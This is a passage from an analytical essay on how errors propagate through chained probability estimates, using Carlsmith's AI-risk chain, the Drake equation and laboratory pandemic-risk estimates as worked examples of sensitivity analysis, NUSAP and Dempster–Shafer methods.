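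An error in the measured step is a reason to revise the other steps only if whatever caused it also affects them. Ajeya Cotra's forecast of METR's time horizon for 2026 turned out to be too low. That is a reason for her to raise similar forecasts of AI capabilities, but a much weaker reason to change an estimate of whether governments could regain control after a trillion-dollar disaster.

A *shared bias* is an error that pushes every step in the same direction by a similar amount. If six values are each too high by a factor of 1.2, their product is too high by a factor of 1.2⁶, or almost three. Independent errors of that typical size would put the product off by a factor of only about 1.6, typically, because they partly cancel. If each of Carlsmith's six values were too high by a factor of 1.2, the correct estimate would be 1.7% instead of 5.1%, and correcting only the timelines step would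 still leave the estimate two and a half times too high.

A forecaster can't detect such a bias from the width of the range around her estimate, because a biased range may be just as narrow as an unbiased one. She needs an outside check, such as measurements or the record of her earlier forecasts.

A shared bias does no harm for some purposes. Kantor wants to help officials divide money between defences. They need only compare the ratios of risk to cost, so the estimates can all be inflated by the same factor without affecting the decision. Similarly, a policy that halves the disempowerment step halves Carlsmith's product whether the starting figure is 5.1% or 1.7%. The bias matters when somebody wants to know how large the risk is, or whether it justifies the cost of the policy.

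### Steps close to 100%

A lognormal quantity has no upper limit, but a probability can't exceed 1. INL treats this conflict as negligible if almost all of the lognormal curve lies below 1. That is often true for equipment failures, which are rare, but not for the steps in Carlsmith's chain.

If each of his steps has a lognormal curve with its median at his value and a log SD of 0.5, part of each curve lies above 100%, which is impossible for a probability. That part is about 3% for the two steps at 40%, 19% for the steps at 65%, 33% for incentives at 80%, and 46% for catastrophe at 95%. The product can also exceed 100%. An estimate with a median of 5% and a log SD of 1.87, as in the chain with one wide step, has a 95th percentile of about 108%.

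The variances of independent log probabilities still add, whatever the shape of their distributions. But assuming a normal distribution for the logs is a mistake when a step's probability is close to 100%. The right value for a step estimated at 95% can be at most about 1.05 times the estimate, but it can be lower by any factor, so large uncertainty about that step must be lopsided.

Forecasters can avoid the problem by using a distribution that stays between 0 and 1, such as the logistic-normal, in which ln[p/(1 − p)], rather than ln p, is normally distributed. INL notes that the logistic-normal is nearly the same as the lognormal for small probabilities and begins to differ when values of about 0.1 or more are reasonably likely. All six of Carlsmith's values are far above 0.1.

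Another is the beta distribution, which has two positive parameters, a and b. Its mean is m = a/(a + b), and its variance is m(1 − m)/(a + b + 1). The forecaster adds one to a each time the event happens and one to b each time it doesn't, so the sum a + b is a rough measure of how much evidence supports the estimate for that step.

The commuter can apply this to her diary. If she starts with a = b = 0.5, a standard choice for someone with no prior information, her 30 late trains in 100 journeys give a mean of 30% with a standard deviation of 4.5 points. Her 15 missed connections on 30 late days give a mean of 50%, with a larger standard deviation of 8.8 points because she has fewer days to count. Goodman's formula then gives 15% for the product, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points.

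Nobody has recorded outcomes for the steps in Carlsmith's chain, but we can calculate how uncertain it would be if each value rested on the equivalent of ten observations, so that a + b = 10. With his values as the means, the relative error is 37% for each step at 40% and 7% for the step at 95%. The same amount of evidence leaves much less relative uncertainty in the higher step because its value is close to the upper limit of 100%. If the errors are independent, the product has a mean of 5.1% and a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points.

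### Monte Carlo sampling

A standard deviation of 3.5 points around 5.1% doesn't give a usable range, because two standard deviations below 5.1% is a negative probability. To get percentiles for a product of bounded probabilities, forecasters usually use Monte Carlo sampling, in which a computer runs the calculation thousands of times with random inputs.

In each round the computer draws one value for every step from that step's distribution and multiplies them. No value can exceed 100%, so the product can't either. One round might produce 71%, 83%, 22%, 58%, 47% and 97%, for a product of 3.4%. Another might produce 60%, 75%, 55%, 70%, 52% and 93%, for a product of 8.4%. After 10,000 rounds the computer sorts the products. The 500th from the bottom is approximately the 5th percentile, and the 500th from the top is approximately the 95th.

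Based on a series approximation, a simulation of the chain with ten imaginary observations per step should give a median of a little over 4% and a 90% range of about 1% to about 12%. The range extends much further above the median than below it, which "5.1% plus or minus 3.5" would not show.

Sampling can also include correlated errors. In each round the computer first draws a number for the forecaster's general pessimism, shifts all six distributions up or down by it, and then draws a value for each step. A shared bias is harder to deal with, because someone has to suspect it before they can add it to the model.

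Probabilistic methods of this kind are the most common way to represent uncertainty in risk management, according to *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (Kutej and Rass, 2026), a review that started from about 370 publications. In simple cases, there are alternatives to random draws. Kantor, for example, calculates the distribution of a product of two probabilities by numerical integration, with 1 as the upper limit.

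Running more rounds makes the simulation more precise but adds no evidence about the steps. In the example above, 10,000 rounds would determine the mean to within a few hundredths of a percentage point, but the standard deviation would stay at 3.5 points. Kantor recalls an old joke about asking 1,000 people to estimate the size of the emperor's nose. Their average may have a very small standard error even if none of them knows anything about the emperor.

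The more serious difficulty is that the distributions come from expert opinion. Kantor asks experts for a low value, a high value, and a middle value they think is equally likely to be too high or too low. He then asks whether they included the extremes only for completeness or consider them quite likely to be right, because the same three numbers can describe very different beliefs.

Kutej and Rass distinguish random variation from incomplete knowledge, and treat ignorance as a further category, in which people can't meaningfully specify a distribution or even a plausible range. They warn that methods designed for random variation may represent incomplete knowledge badly. Forecasters who simulate a step based on opinion still have to supply a distribution, and the output will look equally precise whether or not they had good reasons for that distribution.

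Forecasters can at least check how much their choice of imaginary observations matters. If a forecaster cuts the disempowerment step from ten imaginary observations to two, the standard deviation of Carlsmith's product rises from 3.5 to 4.9 points. If she instead keeps ten there and raises the timelines step from ten to a thousand, the standard deviation falls to 3.2. Data on AI progress might one day justify the thousand, but nobody has data that could settle whether the disempowerment step should have ten observations or two.

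## When the least-supported step decides the result, and when it does not

Carlsmith's disempowerment and catastrophe steps are both opinions with no data behind them, but they affect his result very differently. Lowering disempowerment from 40% to 10% would cut his result from 5.1% to 1.3%, and raising it to 80% would increase the result to 10.3%. Lowering catastrophe from 95% to 80% would only reduce the result to 4.3%, and raising it to 100% would give 5.4%.

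A step's support is the quality of its evidence, and its width is how far apart its plausible values lie. A step's share of the final spread depends on its width compared with the widths of all the other steps, so a poorly supported step may matter a lot or hardly at all.

Estimates based on opinion can fall within a narrow range. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), the answers of 1,321 AI researchers varied five times as much as those of 241 language models to the same question. The models are unlikely to have better evidence than the researchers, and probably agree because they learned from similar text. Measurements can also be imprecise, as with METR's interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which ran from 5 to 66 hours.

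When steps are multiplied, the uncertainty each one adds depends on the ratio between the ends of its range, so comparing widths in percentage points can mislead. A range of 1% to 5% spans a factor of 5, while the seemingly less certain range of 60% to 90% spans a factor of 1.5. If all values within each range are equally likely, the squared relative error of the first is 11 times that of the second.

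### A step's share of the spread

Engineers and climate modellers often use Sobol' indices to find out which inputs to a model matter most. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs* (2018) defines the *first-order sensitivity index* of an input as the part of the output's variance due to that input alone. According to *A new paradigm for global sensitivity analysis* (2024), analysts use this index to find the input whose true value, if known, would reduce their uncertainty most.

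For a product of independent steps, the index follows from Goodman's formula. Let M be the product of the average values of all the steps, and let G be a step's squared relative error. The variance of the whole product is then

M² × [(1 + G₁)(1 + G₂) … (1 + Gₙ) − 1].

Now suppose a forecaster is about to learn the true value of step i and nothing else. Her new estimate will be that value times the averages of the other steps. Before she learns it, the variance of this new estimate is M² × Gᵢ. Dividing this by the total variance gives the index:

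Sᵢ = Gᵢ / [(1 + G₁)(1 + G₂) … (1 + Gₙ) − 1].

Each step's share has the same denominator, so the step with the largest relative error has the largest share. Owen, Dick and Chen (2013) work out the variance components of a product in *Higher order Sobol' indices* and reach the same conclusion.

In an invented two-step chain, the data-based step has an average of 50% and a standard deviation of 10 points, so its G is 0.04. The other step is pure opinion. The table shows how the variance divides between the two steps for different opinions.

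| Range of the opinion step | Share of the data-based step | Share of the opinion step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1, all values equally likely | 98% | 2% |
| 0.001 to 0.8, all values equally likely | 10% | 86% |
| 0.001 to 0.8, evenly spread on a log scale | 2% | 95% |

(The last two rows fall short of 100% because the effect of an error in one step depends on the value of the other, and this part of the variance belongs to both.)

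In the first row, the forecaster has no data for the second step, but this barely affects the result, so she should spend her time improving the measurement. In the last row, even a perfect measurement would remove only about 2% of the variance on average.

Real opinions about AI risk are nearly as far apart as 0.001 and 0.8. The middle 90% of the AI researchers' answers in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* ran from 0% to 70%. Their mean was 16.2% and their standard deviation was 23.0 points, which makes G about 2.0, compared with 2.35 for the opinion step in the last row. This is only a rough comparison, because the researchers were estimating the whole risk and the variation was between people.

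A step with a high mean probability can't have a large relative error, however little anyone knows about it. A probability p is at most 1, so p² is at most p, and the average of p² is at most the step's mean, m. Since 1 + G is the average of p² divided by m², it is at most 1/m, and G is at most 1/m − 1. That limit is about 0.05 for a step at 95%, 1.5 for a step at 40%, and 99 for a step at 1%. G reaches the limit when the forecaster believes perfect evidence would show the step to be either certain or impossible.

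The same index can be calculated for Carlsmith's chain. As before, each value rests on the equivalent of ten observations, except that in the last two columns one step rests on only two. Carlsmith published no such distributions, so the shares are illustrative.

| Step | Ten observations everywhere | Only two for disempowerment | Only two for catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines (65%) | 11% | 5% | 10% |
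| Incentives (80%) | 5% | 2% | 5% |
| Alignment difficulty (40%) | 30% | 15% | 28% |
| High-impact failures (65%) | 11% | 5% | 10% |
| Disempowerment (40%) | 30% | 54% | 28% |
| Catastrophe (95%) | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Several steps jointly | 13% | 18% | 14% |

The least-supported step accounts for more than half of the variance if that step is disempowerment, but only 4% if it is catastrophe. Catastrophe's share would reach only 10% even at the mathematical limit. The timelines step has the best data, and it accounts for about a tenth or less of the variance in every column, so better data on AI progress would do little to narrow this estimate.

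These shares assume independent errors. In the earlier example of six equally wide steps with correlations of 0.5, learning any one step removes 58% of the log variance, because the forecaster also learns something about the other five. The six figures add up to 350%, so they can't be shares of a whole. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs* examines Shapley effects, which handle this by averaging an input's contribution over every order in which someone could learn the inputs.

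### Plotting support against influence

A bigger problem is that the index is calculated from the forecaster's own values and ranges. The catastrophe step has a small share because Carlsmith put it at 95%, a number that a reader may reject. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* doesn't assume that it is always good for humans to keep power, and allows that sophisticated AI systems might deserve moral concern. A reader who thought a future run by such systems could well be good might give the step 30%, which would cut the product to 1.6%. The index doesn't reflect this possible disagreement, because it measures only the uncertainty that the forecaster admits to.

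Environmental scientists have a method, called NUSAP, for showing influence and support together. In *Combining Quantitative and Qualitative Measures of Uncertainty in Model‐Based Environmental Assessment*, Van Der Sluijs, Craye and colleagues (2005) describe their experience with it in four case studies. NUSAP is named after the five things it records about a number: numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. The pedigree is a set of scores for how the number was produced, such as whether it rests on direct measurements and whether anyone has checked it against independent data.

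The NUSAP diagnostic diagram plots how strongly each input influences the result against how well supported that input is. The inputs to worry about are those with high influence and low support. Work on an input with low support and low influence can usually wait.

Nobody seems to have scored Carlsmith's steps on support and influence, but a rough scoring isn't difficult. Disempowerment has poor support and a large influence on the result. Alignment difficulty is similar, though its support is somewhat better because researchers can at least run experiments on related questions. Timelines has the best support and a modest influence. Catastrophe has poor support and, if one accepts a probability near 95%, very little influence.

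The pedigree scores are opinions too. PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, says in its guide to the method that the scores will generally come from the judgement of more than one expert. In its example, six experts scored a single parameter for gas depletion in an energy model. Two people who disagree about Carlsmith's chain may also disagree about where its steps belong on the diagram. But they would then be arguing about the evidence for a particular step, which is probably easier to resolve than an argument about the overall 5% estimate.

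### Why a measured step can set a ceiling but not a floor

The share of the spread misses something else that a data-based step can do. No probability exceeds 1, so multiplying by another step can only lower a product or leave it unchanged. For any step i,

P = pᵢ × (the product of the other steps) ≤ pᵢ.

If good data show that one necessary step has a probability of 1 in 1,000, that figure is a *ceiling* on the overall risk estimate, whatever probabilities people assign to the other steps.

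Unlike an upper limit, a lower limit on one step does not carry over to the whole product. If five of six steps are certain and the sixth is an opinion that could be anywhere from 0 to 1, the product equals the sixth step, so it could also be anywhere from 0 to 1. To get a floor for the product, a forecaster needs a lower limit for *every* step and multiplies those limits together. The same difficulty affects the Drake equation, which is used to estimate the number of civilisations in our galaxy.

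Data on one step can put a useful ceiling on the whole estimate, as it does for asteroid impact. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* treats this as the exceptional case because astronomers can estimate how often impacts large enough to cause a global catastrophe occur. Suppose, purely for illustration, that they put the chance of such an impact in the next century at 1 in 10,000. Opinions on the chance that it would then kill everyone might run from 1% to 100%, because that depends on food stocks, politics and luck. The risk of extinction from such an impact would then be between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000.

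These limits differ by a factor of 100, and the opinion step accounts for all of that spread on a log scale. The astronomers' rate still matters, because it lets a government be confident that the risk is no more than 1 in 10,000, which is enough for many decisions. Shares of the spread don't show this contribution. If the astronomers' rate were too low by a factor of three, the ceiling would rise to 3 in 10,000 and still be useful.

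A ceiling doesn't require a conditional probability. The commuter misses her connection on 20 days in 100 for any reason, so a late train and a missed connection can't both happen on more than 20 days in 100, and the correct figure is 15. The 7% rate at which she misses her connection when her first train is on time is not a valid ceiling, because it leaves out the days when that train is late.

Records of today's AI systems have the same defect, so a low rate of serious damage in them can't set an upper limit on the probabilities in Carlsmith's later steps. The timelines step comes first, so strong evidence that APS systems are very unlikely by 2070 would limit his whole product to a low value. The available data instead point towards a high probability for that step, which limits the product very little.

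The next table shows how far Carlsmith's 5.1% would move if new evidence changed one step and left the other five alone.

| Step | His value | Product if the step is certain | Product if the step is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 7.9% | 0.08% |
| Incentives | 80% | 6.4% | 0.06% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 12.8% | 0.13% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 7.9% | 0.08% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 12.8% | 0.13% |
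| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% | 0.05% |

Raising the probability that APS systems will be feasible by 2070 from 65% to 100% increases the estimate only to 7.9%, a factor of about 1.5. Lowering that probability can reduce the estimate by any factor. A probability of 1% would divide the estimate by 65, and 0.1% would divide it by 650.

The 7.9% depends on the other five values staying the same, and they might not. If APS systems arrive in 2030 rather than 2060, a failure could happen in any of 30 more years before the deadline, and researchers have less time to prepare. But *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* mentions that timing affects how much we can learn about the danger from today's systems. A short timeline would make today's evidence more relevant, and that evidence could raise or lower the values for the later steps. So timelines data could lift the estimate above 7.9%, but only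 through new judgements about the steps that have no such data.

A person who thinks one step is almost impossible can get a very low estimate without any measurements. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) represents the view of the AI researcher Yann LeCun by giving one of its four factors a value of 0.5 and the other three 0.01 each. The result is 0.01%. Better data on the factor set at 0.5 would give someone who finds the other three values plausible little reason to change her mind. But the low estimate is also an opinion, so other people don't have to treat it as an upper limit.

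A ceiling also applies only to the route that the chain describes. An asteroid catastrophe requires an impact, so a ceiling on the probability of an impact is a ceiling on the whole risk. But Carlsmith's chain leaves out some routes to an AI catastrophe. If data showed only a 1% chance of strong incentives to build APS systems, his product would be at most 1%, but the total risk of an AI catastrophe could be higher.

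### Leaving the opinion steps blank

A forecaster who has no idea how likely a step is could refuse to give it a number. The step's probability could then be anything from 0 to 1, and the overall estimate anything from 0 to the product of the other steps. If Carlsmith gave no number for disempowerment, his estimate would range from 0% to 12.8%. If he also gave none for alignment difficulty, it would range from 0% to 32.1%.

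Learning more about one step can widen the forecaster's interval. With the two steps blank, raising timelines from 65% to 100% moves the upper end from 32.1% to 49.4%. The lower end stays at zero until she sets a lower limit above zero on both blank steps. If she says that each is between 10% and 90%, the interval with timelines at 65% becomes 0.3% to 26%. That looks much more informative, but its lower end rests on her opinions about those two steps.

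An interval for the chain is also not an interval for the total risk. Amarger, Dubois and Prade (1991), in *Constraint Propagation with Imprecise Conditional Probabilities*, study what can be concluded from linked conditional probabilities when some information is missing. Suppose B leads to C, and we know P(B) and P(C | B) but not how often C happens without B. Then

P(B) × P(C | B) ≤ P(C) ≤ P(B) × P(C | B) + 1 − P(B).

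The upper limit allows for C happening every time B doesn't. If the commuter had recorded only the days when her first train was late, she would know that she misses her connection on 15% to 85% of all days, but not that the true figure is 20%.

In Carlsmith's chain, the first five steps together have a probability of 5.4%. The same formula puts the total probability of existential catastrophe between 5.1% and 99.7%, so the chain alone barely limits how high the total risk could be. The upper limit comes down only because Carlsmith judges that other routes add a "percentage point or two".

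The limits become useless if the figures apply under different conditions. Suppose the commuter knows that her train is late on 30% of Mondays, and that she misses her connection on half of all late days. Late Mondays might be nothing like other late days, so without an assumption that links the two figures, her chance of missing the connection on a Monday could be anything from 0 to 1, as Amarger and colleagues show.

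Many people would put 50% on a step they know nothing about, but the final number then looks like any other estimate. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, setting all four factors to 0.5, which the paper calls "radical agnosticism", gives a risk of close to 20%. (Its formula is not a simple product, which would give 6.25%.) Someone who thinks transformative AI is inevitable and probably uncontrollable, but will most likely be well aligned, also gets about 20%. A reader who sees only the 20% can't tell which of these different views produced it.

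### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes a way to keep unknowns explicit. He asks the reader for the chances of rolling a star on a six-sided die with only three sides visible. One visible side has a star, two are blank, and the three hidden sides could be anything.

One of the die's three visible sides has a star, so the evidence for a star amounts to 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. The other two visible sides have no star, which leaves four sides that might have one, so a star has a Plausibility of 4/6. Someone who has to give a single probability might say 1/3, because a third of the visible sides have stars. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from the three unseen sides and would disappear if someone turned the die over.

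These quantities come from Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence. Lohn writes an assessment as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that the event will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). For the die, the numbers are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Belief is C and Plausibility is C + I. Lohn calculates the probability as C/(C + N), which leaves out I.

Two experts who both say 25% may therefore mean different things. One might have C = 0.25, N = 0.75 and no ignorance, so Belief and Plausibility are both 25%. The other might have C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and I = 0.996, which means almost no evidence either way and a Plausibility of 99.7%. Lohn thinks policymakers should ask how likely a catastrophe is and how strong the evidence is for and against it. Lohn's formula gives 0/0 for a completely ignorant expert, so that expert has no probability to report.

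Lohn applies the method to single claims and to groups of experts, but it also works for a chain of steps. If the evidence about each step is independent, the Beliefs multiply and so do the Plausibilities. Suppose a player wins if a fair coin lands heads and the half-hidden die then shows a star. The Belief that she wins is 1/2 × 1/6, or 1/12, and the Plausibility is 1/2 × 4/6, or 1/3. The Plausibility is four times the Belief, as it was for the die alone, so knowing the coin's exact probability has not reduced the ratio.

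If heads came up only once in 1,000 tosses, the Plausibility of winning would be at most 1 in 1,000, so the coin can still set an upper limit. But if all three visible sides of the die were blank, the Belief in a win would be zero for any coin, even one that always landed heads. Likewise, if nothing is known about the disempowerment step in Carlsmith's chain, the Belief in the product is zero and its Plausibility is 12.8%, the same limits as when he leaves the step blank.

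The die example makes the method look easier than it is, because everyone knows a die has six sides and can count the ones they haven't seen. An expert assessing disempowerment has no such count of what they don't know, so they have to guess a value for I as well. Lohn accepts that Belief and Plausibility are still attempts to quantify the unknowable, and that people have had less practice estimating them than probabilities. He also warns against always reading them as lower and upper limits on a probability, especially after an analyst has combined experts who disagree.

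In one of his examples, two invented experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the rest of each assessment is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32% and the Plausibility is 100%. If the rest is certainty that there will be no catastrophe, one standard rule for combining the assessments gives a Belief and a Plausibility of 4.2%. Another rule treats the experts' disagreement as ignorance and gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. The combined Belief therefore ranges from 3% to 32%, depending on which rule the analyst picks and what she assumes the experts meant by the rest.

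## Three estimates outside AI in which some factors were measured

Like AI forecasters, astronomers multiply good measurements by guesses when they estimate how many civilisations the galaxy contains. Biologists do the same to estimate the risk that a laboratory starts a pandemic, and an engineer at Stanford did it to estimate the risk of nuclear war. The measurements helped in all three cases, but they seldom made the final number much more precise.

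### The Drake equation

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues where all the aliens were. The galaxy has so many stars that even a small chance of intelligent life around each one seems to imply a great many civilisations, yet we see no sign of any. This is the Fermi paradox. People usually work out how many civilisations to expect with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors:

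N = stars formed per year × fraction with planets × habitable planets per planetary system × fraction of those that develop life × fraction of those that develop intelligence × fraction of those that become detectable × years for which they stay detectable.

N is the number of civilisations in the Milky Way that we could detect. Errors in its factors combine as errors in the steps of a chain estimate do, although N isn't a probability. Astronomers can measure the first three factors. The Earth is our only example for the next three, and we have no example for the last, since nobody knows how long our own civilisation will survive.

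Published values of N, the Drake equation's estimate of the number of detectable civilizations in our galaxy, run from 0.0003 to 100 million. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that even this range is too narrow. Nearly everyone who uses the equation enters a single number for each of its seven factors, as if each were known exactly.

They show the effect with an invented example. Nine factors multiply to give the chance that a civilisation arises at a given star, and all we know about each factor is that it lies between 0 and 0.2. Using the midpoint, 0.1, for all nine gives a chance of one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, that makes 100 civilisations on average, and the chance that the galaxy is empty is e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 in 10⁴⁴. If a computer instead draws each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time.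 There are still 100 civilisations on average, but a minority of very crowded galaxies raises the average, and many of the others have hardly any.

Sandberg and colleagues then did this with real values. They collected published estimates of each factor, picked one at random for each, multiplied them, and repeated this many times. A draw might combine one author's high estimate for life with another's low estimate for intelligence. The median was 100 civilisations, but 30% of the draws gave fewer than one.

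They also ran the simulation with their own view of what scientists know about each factor. The table shows the ranges they used. The last column gives each factor's share of the log variance, which they didn't publish but which follows from their distributions.

| Factor | Range | Share of the spread |
|---|---|---|
| Stars formed per year | 1 to 100 | 0.04% |
| Fraction with planets | 0.1 to 1 | 0.01% |
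| Habitable planets per system | 0.1 to 1 | 0.01% |
| Fraction that develop life | Less than 10⁻⁵⁰ to 1 | 99.2% |
| Fraction that develop intelligence | 0.001 to 1 | 0.1% |
| Fraction that become detectable | 0.01 to 1 | 0.04% |
| Years detectable | 100 to 10 billion | 0.6% |

For every factor except life, the values are evenly spread on a log scale. A factor spread evenly over k powers of ten has a variance of k²/12 on that scale. The factor in the first row covers two powers of ten, so its variance is 0.33, and the factor in the last row covers eight, so its variance is 5.3.

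To estimate the fraction of habitable planets with life, Sandberg and colleagues started from x, the expected number of times life begins on such a planet. That fraction is 1 − e⁻ˣ, which is close to 1 when x is large and close to x when x is small. They gave x a lognormal distribution with a median of one and a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten. In about half of the draws, most habitable planets have life. In the other half, the fraction can be almost any tiny number, and this long tail gives the factor a variance of about 852.

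The argument for a range as wide as 50 powers of ten is mostly about chemistry. Life may have needed a thin film of material in an unusual place, or it might have been able to start anywhere in an ocean. This alone makes the available volume uncertain by 20 powers of ten or more. The rate of the reactions is even more uncertain. Sandberg and colleagues compare it to protein folding, where a random search for the right shape would take more than 10²⁰⁰ times the age of the universe. Real proteins fold quickly because evolution has shaped them, but the first living things had no earlier evolution to shape them. Something else may have helped them form, but nobody knows what.

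With these ranges, the mean of N is 27 million and the median is 0.32. The chance that we are alone is 52% for the galaxy and 38% for the observable universe. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that an empty sky should not surprise us, so there is no paradox to explain. The life factor alone is enough to produce this result. When they set every other factor to the most optimistic value in the literature, with no uncertainty, the two chances were still 41% and 32%.

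The astronomers' work adds almost nothing to the precision of this estimate. Knowing all three of their factors exactly would remove only about 0.06% of the log variance. If biologists settled the life factor instead, how long a civilisation stays detectable would account for 77% of the remaining log variance, and the three astronomical factors together for 7%.

### Fodor's reply

James Fodor objects in *The Fermi Paradox has not been dissolved* that the result depends on this one distribution, and he sees no clear justification for it. He thinks early life probably had chemical catalysts we don't know about, which would make a comparison with random protein folding misleading.

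Fodor also points out that life appeared early in the Earth's history, which suggests that it starts easily. Sandberg and colleagues give this little weight, because we could only find ourselves on a planet where life had started in time to produce us. Fodor answers that we might equally have found ourselves on an Earth nine billion years old, where life had taken much longer. That is doubtful, since the Earth will probably not stay habitable for that long. The early start is some evidence that life is common, but it is hard to say how strong that evidence is.

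When Fodor gave the life factor a range based on published estimates and left the other factors unchanged, the chance that we are alone in the galaxy was 50%, about the same as before. The chance that we are alone in the observable universe fell from 38% to 0.004%. So the claim about the whole universe depends on the enormous tail, but the claim about our galaxy can hold without it. But with Fodor's preferred values, which put the life factor between 0.01 and 1 and also count habitable moons, the chance that we are alone in the galaxy is only about 6%.

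Some of his criticisms are weaker. His attempt to reproduce the original result gave 26% for the observable universe instead of 38%, but he seems to have accidentally used a narrower distribution. A standard deviation of 50 in natural logarithms, only about 22 powers of ten, gives almost exactly his figures.

Fodor also thinks the method is biased towards low answers, because a fraction can't go above 1 but can be as small as one likes. He says that even discovering another way for life to begin would widen the uncertainty and so make life look rarer. But a forecaster who learns of another route should *add* its probability to the life factor, which makes life look more common. Multiplying fractions is not a mistake in itself. Fodor makes a stronger point when he says that the ranges for these fractions depend a good deal on who chose them.

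The choice of ranges also determines what people learn from new evidence. Sandberg and colleagues updated their estimate on the fact that nobody has found any aliens. Depending on what they counted as evidence, the chance that we are alone in the galaxy rose to between 53% and 99.6%. Their median for the life factor fell by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, while their median for the lifetime of civilisations fell by at most a factor of about two. They therefore think that finding no aliens mainly shows that life is rare, and is only weak evidence that civilisations like ours soon die out. But the evidence was about the product of all the factors, and it lowered the life factor most because they had been least sure of that one.

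### How small the unmeasured part would have to be

Frank and Sullivan (2015), in *A New Empirical Constraint on the Prevalence of Technological Species*, made better use of the astronomers' data by not estimating the biology. They asked how unlikely a technological species would have to be for humanity to be the only one that has ever existed.

This removes lifetimes from the problem, since a species counts even if it died out long ago. It also lets them split the remaining factors in two:

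number of technological species ever = habitable-zone planets × chance that such a planet ever produces one.

They take 2 × 10²² stars in the observable universe, planets around nearly all of them, and an average of 0.2 planets per star in the habitable zone, where temperatures could suit life. That makes 4 × 10²¹ planets. To be conservative, they count humanity as probably alone only if the expected number of technological species is 0.01, so that a hundred reruns of the universe's history would produce just one. The chance per planet would then have to be

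0.01 ÷ (4 × 10²¹) = 2.5 × 10⁻²⁴.

They call this the "pessimism line". Anyone who thinks we are the only technological species that has ever existed must believe that the chance per planet is around this value or lower. The Milky Way alone has about 60 billion habitable-zone planets, so the expected number of technological species in it is one when the chance per planet is one in 60 billion.

Without the measurements, nobody could say where the line is. Until recently, as Frank and Sullivan note, astronomers couldn't rule out that habitable-zone planets were extremely rare. Even a tenfold error in the count would now move the line only from about 10⁻²⁴ to 10⁻²³ or 10⁻²⁵, which is trivial next to the disagreement about biology.

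But astronomers can't tell whether the true value is above or below this threshold. With the ranges that Sandberg and colleagues use for life and intelligence, there is about a one-in-three chance that it is below. With Fodor's ranges, the product of those two factors is never less than one in a million, so it is always far above the threshold. (Both figures are calculated here from their ranges.) Frank and Sullivan go too far when they describe their result as a lower bound on the probability that another technological species has evolved, because they found only a threshold, and whether the true value exceeds it is still a matter of opinion.

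*Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) extends the approach to civilisations that are active now. This is closer to what Fermi asked, but the estimate then depends again on how long civilisations last, which nobody has measured either.

The same method works much less well for Carlsmith's chain. Frank and Sullivan's measured factor is a count of planets, and it is so large that the threshold for the remaining factors is extremely small. The timelines step is a probability, so it can't have that effect. For the whole product to exceed 1%, the other five steps have to multiply to more than 1.5% if the timelines step is 65%, and to more than 1% if it is 100%. A sceptic who doubted that the other five steps came to 1.5% would probably also doubt that they came to 1%.

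### Enhanced influenza viruses

Some virologists alter dangerous viruses in the laboratory, for example to find out which changes would let a strain of influenza spread more easily. A worker could catch an altered virus and start a pandemic. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the US government paused new funding for such experiments in October 2014. It lifted the pause in December 2017, once it had a system for overseeing them.

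In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) argue that even a moderately sized research programme would put many lives at risk under optimistic assumptions. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby published an estimate of the risk later that year, and the virologist Ron Fouchier published his own in 2015. Both estimates drew on records of laboratory accidents, but they differed by many orders of magnitude.

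The simplest version of the calculation has two steps:

pandemics per laboratory-year = infections of workers per laboratory-year × chance that an infected worker starts a pandemic.

Accident records provide some data for the infection step. But accidents are rare, and few involve the virus in question, so the analyst has to decide which laboratories and organisms are similar enough to count. In an invented example, a broad set of laboratories has had two infections in 1,000 laboratory-years, neither with a virus. An analyst who counts both infections gets a rate of 0.2% a year, while one who counts only viral infections has none. Having no infections in 1,000 laboratory-years makes a rate above about 0.3% a year unlikely, because a higher rate would have produced at least one infection more than 95% of the time. But it doesn't show how far below 0.3% the true rate is.

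That leaves a lot of room for opinion inside the data-based step. The second analyst might argue that the laboratory he has in mind has better equipment than most, vaccinates its staff, and quarantines anyone who has been exposed. If he thinks each precaution cuts the risk by a factor of ten, his estimate falls by a factor of 1,000. Unless someone has measured the effect of the precautions, those three factors are opinions. Multiplying them also assumes that the precautions fail independently, and they might not. For example, a worker who doesn't notice a torn glove won't report the exposure, so nobody will quarantine her.

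Experts have limited room to disagree about the second step if the virus spreads well between people. In a standard simple model of an outbreak, if each case infects R others on average and R is above 1, a single case starts a large epidemic with probability 1 − 1/R. The rest of the time, the chain of infections dies out by chance. The probability of a large epidemic is 9% when R is 1.1, 33% when R is 1.5 and 50% when R is 2. These values differ by less than a factor of six, so this step will not put two experts who agree that the virus is contagious many orders of magnitude apart.

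In this simple version, wider gaps have to come from two other sources, both of them bridging judgements. One is how much credit the analyst gives to a laboratory's precautions, including any that stop an infected worker from passing the virus on. The other is whether the virus would spread between people at all. Researchers test transmission in animals such as ferrets, and analysts who think the result probably doesn't carry over to humans can make their estimate for the second step as low as they like.

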